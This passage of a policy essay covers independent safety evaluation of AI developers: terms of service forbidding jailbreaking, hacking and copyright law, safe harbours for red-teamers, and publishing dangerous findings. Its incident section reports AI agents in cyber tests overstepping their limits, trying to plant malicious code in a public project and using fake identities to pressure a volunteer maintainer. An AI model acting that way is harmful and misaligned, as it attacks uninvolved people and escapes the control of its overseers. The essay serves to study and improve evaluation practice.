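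In its answers, OpenAI also didn't list former employees among the people its whistleblowing policy protects, while Anthropic and Meta did. Meta admitted that its full policy isn't public. The four companies that didn't answer didn't have to make any comparable admission.

The grades partly made up for this. The reviewers gave OpenAI a B- for information sharing, compared with a D for xAI and a D- for Mistral. But a company's admission gives journalists more to write about than a blank entry does.

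The more access a developer gives evaluators, the worse it can look beside one that refuses. Suppose two developers each have ten serious flaws. One lets evaluators work inside the company, and they find six. The other refuses, and outsiders testing its public product find two. The reports make the cooperative developer look three times as bad, although the two are equally unsafe. METR published flaws in Anthropic's monitoring only because Anthropic had let it look for them. A developer that sees this happen to a competitor may decide to keep evaluators out.

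The most direct remedy is to test refusers' models anyway, with whatever public access exists. Gray Swan's tracker includes models whether or not their developers answered the institute's survey, so it lists results for Grok even though xAI didn't respond. Public tests will still find fewer flaws than embedded ones. Every report should therefore state how much access the evaluators had, and nobody should rank companies by the number of flaws found under different levels of access.

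Evaluators should also report who didn't take part. A useful entry would give the date of the request, the access requested, the terms offered and the reply. It should distinguish a refusal from a missed deadline, a government ban and a case where nobody asked. METR's label "No company involvement" doesn't make these distinctions.

The Future of Life Institute could change its tables in a similar way. "Company did not answer" would be more informative than "No information found" for survey questions that public documents don't settle. The institute could also grade a silent company as if it had no policy, which is how Grossman's buyer would treat a silent seller. That would be fair for questions a company can answer truthfully with little effort or risk, such as whether a written policy exists, but unfair where an honest answer would reveal a security weakness or where the company's government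 forbids one.

Cooperative developers also need something in return. Evaluators can give them time to repair a flaw before publication, then describe the repair alongside the flaw. Regulators can reduce fines for problems that a developer's invited evaluators uncover, as long as the developer didn't already know about them and reports them promptly. Without these conditions, a company could invite evaluators just before a scandal and claim the reduced fine.

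## The legal right to test without permission, and the evaluator's duties

If a developer refuses to allow testing, an evaluator can still test its public chatbot without permission, but usually has to open an account and accept the developer's terms of service first. Those terms often forbid trying to make the model behave badly, which is the main thing a safety test does.

### What the terms forbid

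Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that five providers had in force in November 2025. These are some of the activities that each provider specifically banned:

| Banned activity | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing the platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromising computer systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
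| Designing weapons | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Spreading misinformation | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |

All five providers also ban anything illegal, so an empty cell doesn't mean that the provider allows the activity. The clauses on platform abuse matter most to evaluators because they often forbid breaching a model's guardrails or getting round a ban. Davidson and colleagues concluded that such terms would prohibit independent red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws.

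OpenAI also required users to get its approval for national security work, and the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. A government institute that wanted to test ChatGPT for threats to national security might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission.

Anthropic has since revised its terms. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents, dates the new version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization". It lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser safeguards, and it permits security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. That permission covers using Claude to examine somebody's network, but attacking Claude still requires Anthropic's consent.

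The policy also bans creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. An evaluator who opens a second account to check whether the company is giving the first one special treatment could break that rule, even if every question is harmless.

### What an evaluator risks

The most likely penalty for testing without permission is losing the account, because the developer can impose it without going to court. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. A suspension can also end a researcher's unrelated projects if they depend on the same account.

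A developer can also sue an evaluator for breach of contract, even if the evaluator broke no hacking law. The developer would normally have to prove a loss to win substantial damages. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, probably hadn't broken the American hacking law. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

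The hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money in a police database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because under the Act that depends on whether a person may enter a particular part of a computer, not on their motives.

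This helps an evaluator who types forbidden questions into a chatbot that anyone may use. But the Court expressly left open whether a contract, and not only a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. A developer could argue that its terms do this, or that a jailbreak gets past a technical barrier. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the Commerce Department's NTIA, said that *Van Buren* and other cases hadn't fully dispelled independent researchers' fears.

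*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to AI evaluation. Researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but they feared prosecution because the sites' terms banned false information. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking those terms wouldn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, then dismissed the case as moot. He therefore didn't rule on whether the First Amendment protects such research, and other courts don't have to follow his decision.

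The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It is less clear whether the policy covers tests for problems other than security flaws, such as political bias.

Evaluators should be most careful after a developer bans them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation because it continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. An evaluator who receives a similar letter and opens another account under a false name is in a much weaker legal position than one who only broke the original terms.

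### Copyright law and jailbreaks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A model's software may be such a work, so researchers worried that bypassing its safeguards could break the law even if they copied nothing.

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. An exemption already existed for good-faith security research, and in 2023 researchers asked for another to cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The office recommended against it in 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The office found too little evidence that section 1201 was preventing the research. The researchers' main obstacles were account suspensions and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't have removed.

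The office doubted that some common techniques bypassed an access control in the legal sense, which offers some reassurance to people who test a model by writing prompts. But its recommendation against an exemption isn't a court ruling that jailbreaking is lawful, and it didn't settle what happens if an evaluator breaks through a login system or decrypts a protected file. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, and researchers would have a better case if they could show that section 1201 itself had stopped a test.

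### A safe harbour for good-faith research

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily offer evaluators a safe harbour. In the legal half of the proposal, the developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research, treat that research as authorised under the hacking law, and waive the terms that forbid it. If someone else sued the evaluator, the developer would also make it known that the evaluator had acted in good faith.

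The technical half protects researchers' accounts. The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, gives them a transparent way to appeal, and restores accounts it wrongly suspended. It also promises not to restrict research merely because the results could hurt the company.

In return, researchers must test only the agreed systems, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. They keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across other people's private data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

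Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on a later judgment of what a person did, so a criminal who broke the rules would gain nothing. They also say the developer shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time.

That answer works well for lawsuits, which happen after the event, but less well for suspensions. If a model is helping somebody plan an attack, the developer has to decide immediately whether to cut the user off. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell researchers from criminals, and suggest that universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse through its access keys.

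Advance vetting of evaluators seems necessary now that the strongest models can carry out serious cyberattacks. But if the developer does the vetting, as in Anthropic's programmes for looser safeguards, evaluators still depend on its consent.

Developers have adopted only parts of the proposal. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed people to stress-test its API but made no explicit legal promise, according to a Knight First Amendment Institute post by some of the proposal's authors. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for safe harbours, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

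In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026) covers harmful or unintended behaviour as well as security flaws. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, and waives any terms that would interfere with their work. The statement contains most of the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but no explicit promise about suspensions or appeals. It applies only to the adopting company's own systems, and only to research that the evaluator reports to that company.

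Brundage and colleagues want both kinds of protection for evaluators who can show they have met certain conditions. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing a safe harbour into agreements for embedded assessments, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. That would help invited evaluators but not uninvited ones, who have no such agreement.

### Europe's rule for social media researchers

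The EU's Digital Services Act shows how a law could replace the developer's permission. Researchers studying risks such as disinformation can apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The regulator decides whether the company must provide the data.

To qualify, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, for example because sharing the data would expose trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest another way to provide the data.

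The Act also gives qualified researchers access to data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms of service barred researchers from collecting such data themselves. A voluntary safe harbour can't compel access, because a company that objects won't offer one.

Davidson and colleagues considered it unclear whether the Act covers language models. ChatGPT's search feature is the most likely to be covered, as OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025. Even if the Act applies, it mainly provides data about risks on a service and gives no general right to jailbreak a model. Legislators could combine the two approaches by having a regulator vet evaluators and forbidding developers to suspend or sue those who follow the rules.

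### What makes a mission legitimate

An evaluation can be lawful and still be unfair or careless. No treaty or statute lists the conditions for legitimately evaluating an unwilling AI developer, but rules for other investigations supply most of them.

An evaluator needs a public mandate to compel access but not to use public access, since anyone may buy a product and publish a review of it. In 1985 French competition officials raided 56 companies without a judge's authorisation and seized thousands of documents. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) that the raids violated the companies' rights because the law gave officials too much power with too few safeguards. American rules on inspection warrants impose similar limits.

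The evaluator should normally ask for access before imposing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should first try to resolve their suspicions through consultation whenever possible. Asking can warn the developer and spoil an unannounced test, but an evaluator can request deeper access without revealing when it will test the public product.

An evaluation should be no broader than its question requires. The Convention requires challenge inspectors to use only the methods they need to settle the concern and to avoid unrelated activities. Someone checking whether a developer's model can attack networks may need logs of past attacks, but has no obvious need for customers' conversations about their health.

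The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government that tests imported products to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones. The rule covers goods, so it may not apply to a hosted model, but it is a sensible standard for evaluators. A government that publishes unflattering results about foreign models should run the same tests on its own country's models and publish those results too. This would help answer the complaints about CAISI's impartiality.

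The evaluator must also protect what it collects and use it only for the evaluation. The US used a weapons inspection in Iraq to gather its own intelligence, which gave the inspectors' critics a powerful argument. The UN General Assembly's 1991 declaration on fact-finding requires members of UN missions to take no instructions from governments and to keep what they learn confidential even after the mission ends.

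A well-meaning evaluator can still fail to keep information safe. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that held a developer's model weights would be a far more attractive target, so evaluators should usually examine weights on the developer's premises.

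The 1991 declaration gives the states concerned a chance to comment on the facts at every stage and to have their comments published alongside the findings. Developers should have the same right, with a deadline for comments so that they can't delay publication indefinitely. The evaluator also needs an outside reviewer who can investigate complaints and require corrections.

### The case for sovereignty and property

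A government could insist that good procedure can't replace its consent. The same UN declaration requires a fact-finding mission to get a state's prior consent before entering, unless the UN Charter provides otherwise. Unlike foreign inspectors, the government answers to its citizens for what happens on its territory. A right to inspect without consent would probably also be used mainly by powerful states against weak ones, since the US and China could refuse anyone else's inspectors with few consequences.

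Developers can make a similar argument from property. They spent billions of dollars creating their models, and most have not been shown to have broken any law. An inspector who learns how a model works can't forget it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government may have to pay compensation if it promises to keep a company's data confidential and then discloses it.

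But Monsanto lost most of that case. The Court held that the company had no claim over data it submitted knowing that the law allowed the government to use or disclose them. A legislature can therefore make disclosure to inspectors a condition of selling a dangerous product, provided the conditions are clear in advance. Property rights are a good reason to pay for damage, limit copying and punish leaks, but they don't let the owner veto safety inspections.

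Sovereignty is a stronger objection, at least to physical entry. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged land in the US. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. An AI system that attacks foreign computers raises a similar issue. But the ruling supports a claim for compensation rather than a right to send inspectors, and Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

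Sovereignty is therefore a good reason to keep unauthorised foreign evaluators out of a data centre, but it does not give the developer's home government a similar right to stop another country from testing products sold there.

### When a test harms strangers

An evaluator can also harm people who have nothing to do with the developer. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing with the developers' agreement took actions against real people and organisations on the internet who had not agreed to the tests.

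UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

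These figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often the models would do this elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but it made the test more dangerous, and the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The institute said that faulty instructions in some runs made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the misbehavior.

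UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and other affected parties, then published its account in August. By 1 October it had tightened internet access controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its evaluations.

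According to Country News, OpenAI said the instructions had forbidden the ways its agent used the internet. UK AISI said it hadn't specifically told the agent not to exploit its internet access. The two may have been describing different instructions, but the discrepancy still needs explaining, and an outside reviewer should see the originals. The institute said in August that it planned to have METR conduct an independent review, and that they were still deciding its scope. No public source shows that METR had finished the review by early December. METR has the expertise, but it works in the same small field, so a reviewer from computer security or aviation safety would be useful to add.

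Private evaluators have made similar mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained access to real organisations' systems. Irregular, a private firm, supplied the testing environment, which should have been sealed off from the internet. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had exploited a real website because of another fault in an Irregular environment.

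A developer's safe harbour wouldn't protect an evaluator in these cases, because a developer can't authorise attacks on somebody else's computers. Evaluators who test open-weight models need to be especially careful, since no developer is watching the runs and there may be nobody else who can stop them. They should block internet access unless the test requires it, limit it to approved addresses if it does, and have insurance or public funds to compensate anyone their agents harm.

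### Publishing dangerous findings

Evaluators can also cause harm by publishing what they find. A detailed account of how to make a model help with a biological weapon could help people who want one. But an evaluator who withholds the details asks readers to trust a conclusion they can't check, and the developer may call it false.

The usual 90-day delay works for hosted models because the developer can use the time to fix the flaw. It works less well for open-weight models, since nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. Some flaws affect several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) proposed a shared system that would send reports of these flaws to every company that could help fix them.

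An evaluator should withhold a method if publishing it would give attackers significant new help and users couldn't protect themselves in time. Embarrassment to the developer is not a reason to withhold anything. If attackers already use the method, secrecy may do more harm than good because it mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the methods from two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. Officials had no working system for sharing those methods with scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full. Before they find something dangerous, AI evaluators should decide who may see the methods they withhold.

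Even when the method is secret, the evaluator can publish the model version, the dates, the kind of harm, the level of access, and the number of attempts and successes. If a model gave dangerous help in 12 of 100 independent attempts, readers can calculate that the true rate in those conditions is probably between 7% and 20%. They can't judge whether the help was really dangerous, so a second team chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator should repeat the test and publish its own verdict.

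The evaluator can also prove later that it didn't change its evidence. A hash function turns a document into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find a different document with the same code. The evaluator publishes

h = H(r, report),

where *H* is the hash function, *r* is a long random number and *h* is the code. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short report and checking whether their guess produces the same code. When the evaluator eventually releases the report and *r*, anyone can recalculate *h* and confirm that the text is the original.

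A matching code shows only that the report hasn't changed, not that it is correct. It would still help if a refuser accused the evaluator of inventing evidence after hearing the company's reply. Before asking for that reply, the evaluator should publish the code and a date on which an outside panel will decide whether the methods still need to be secret.
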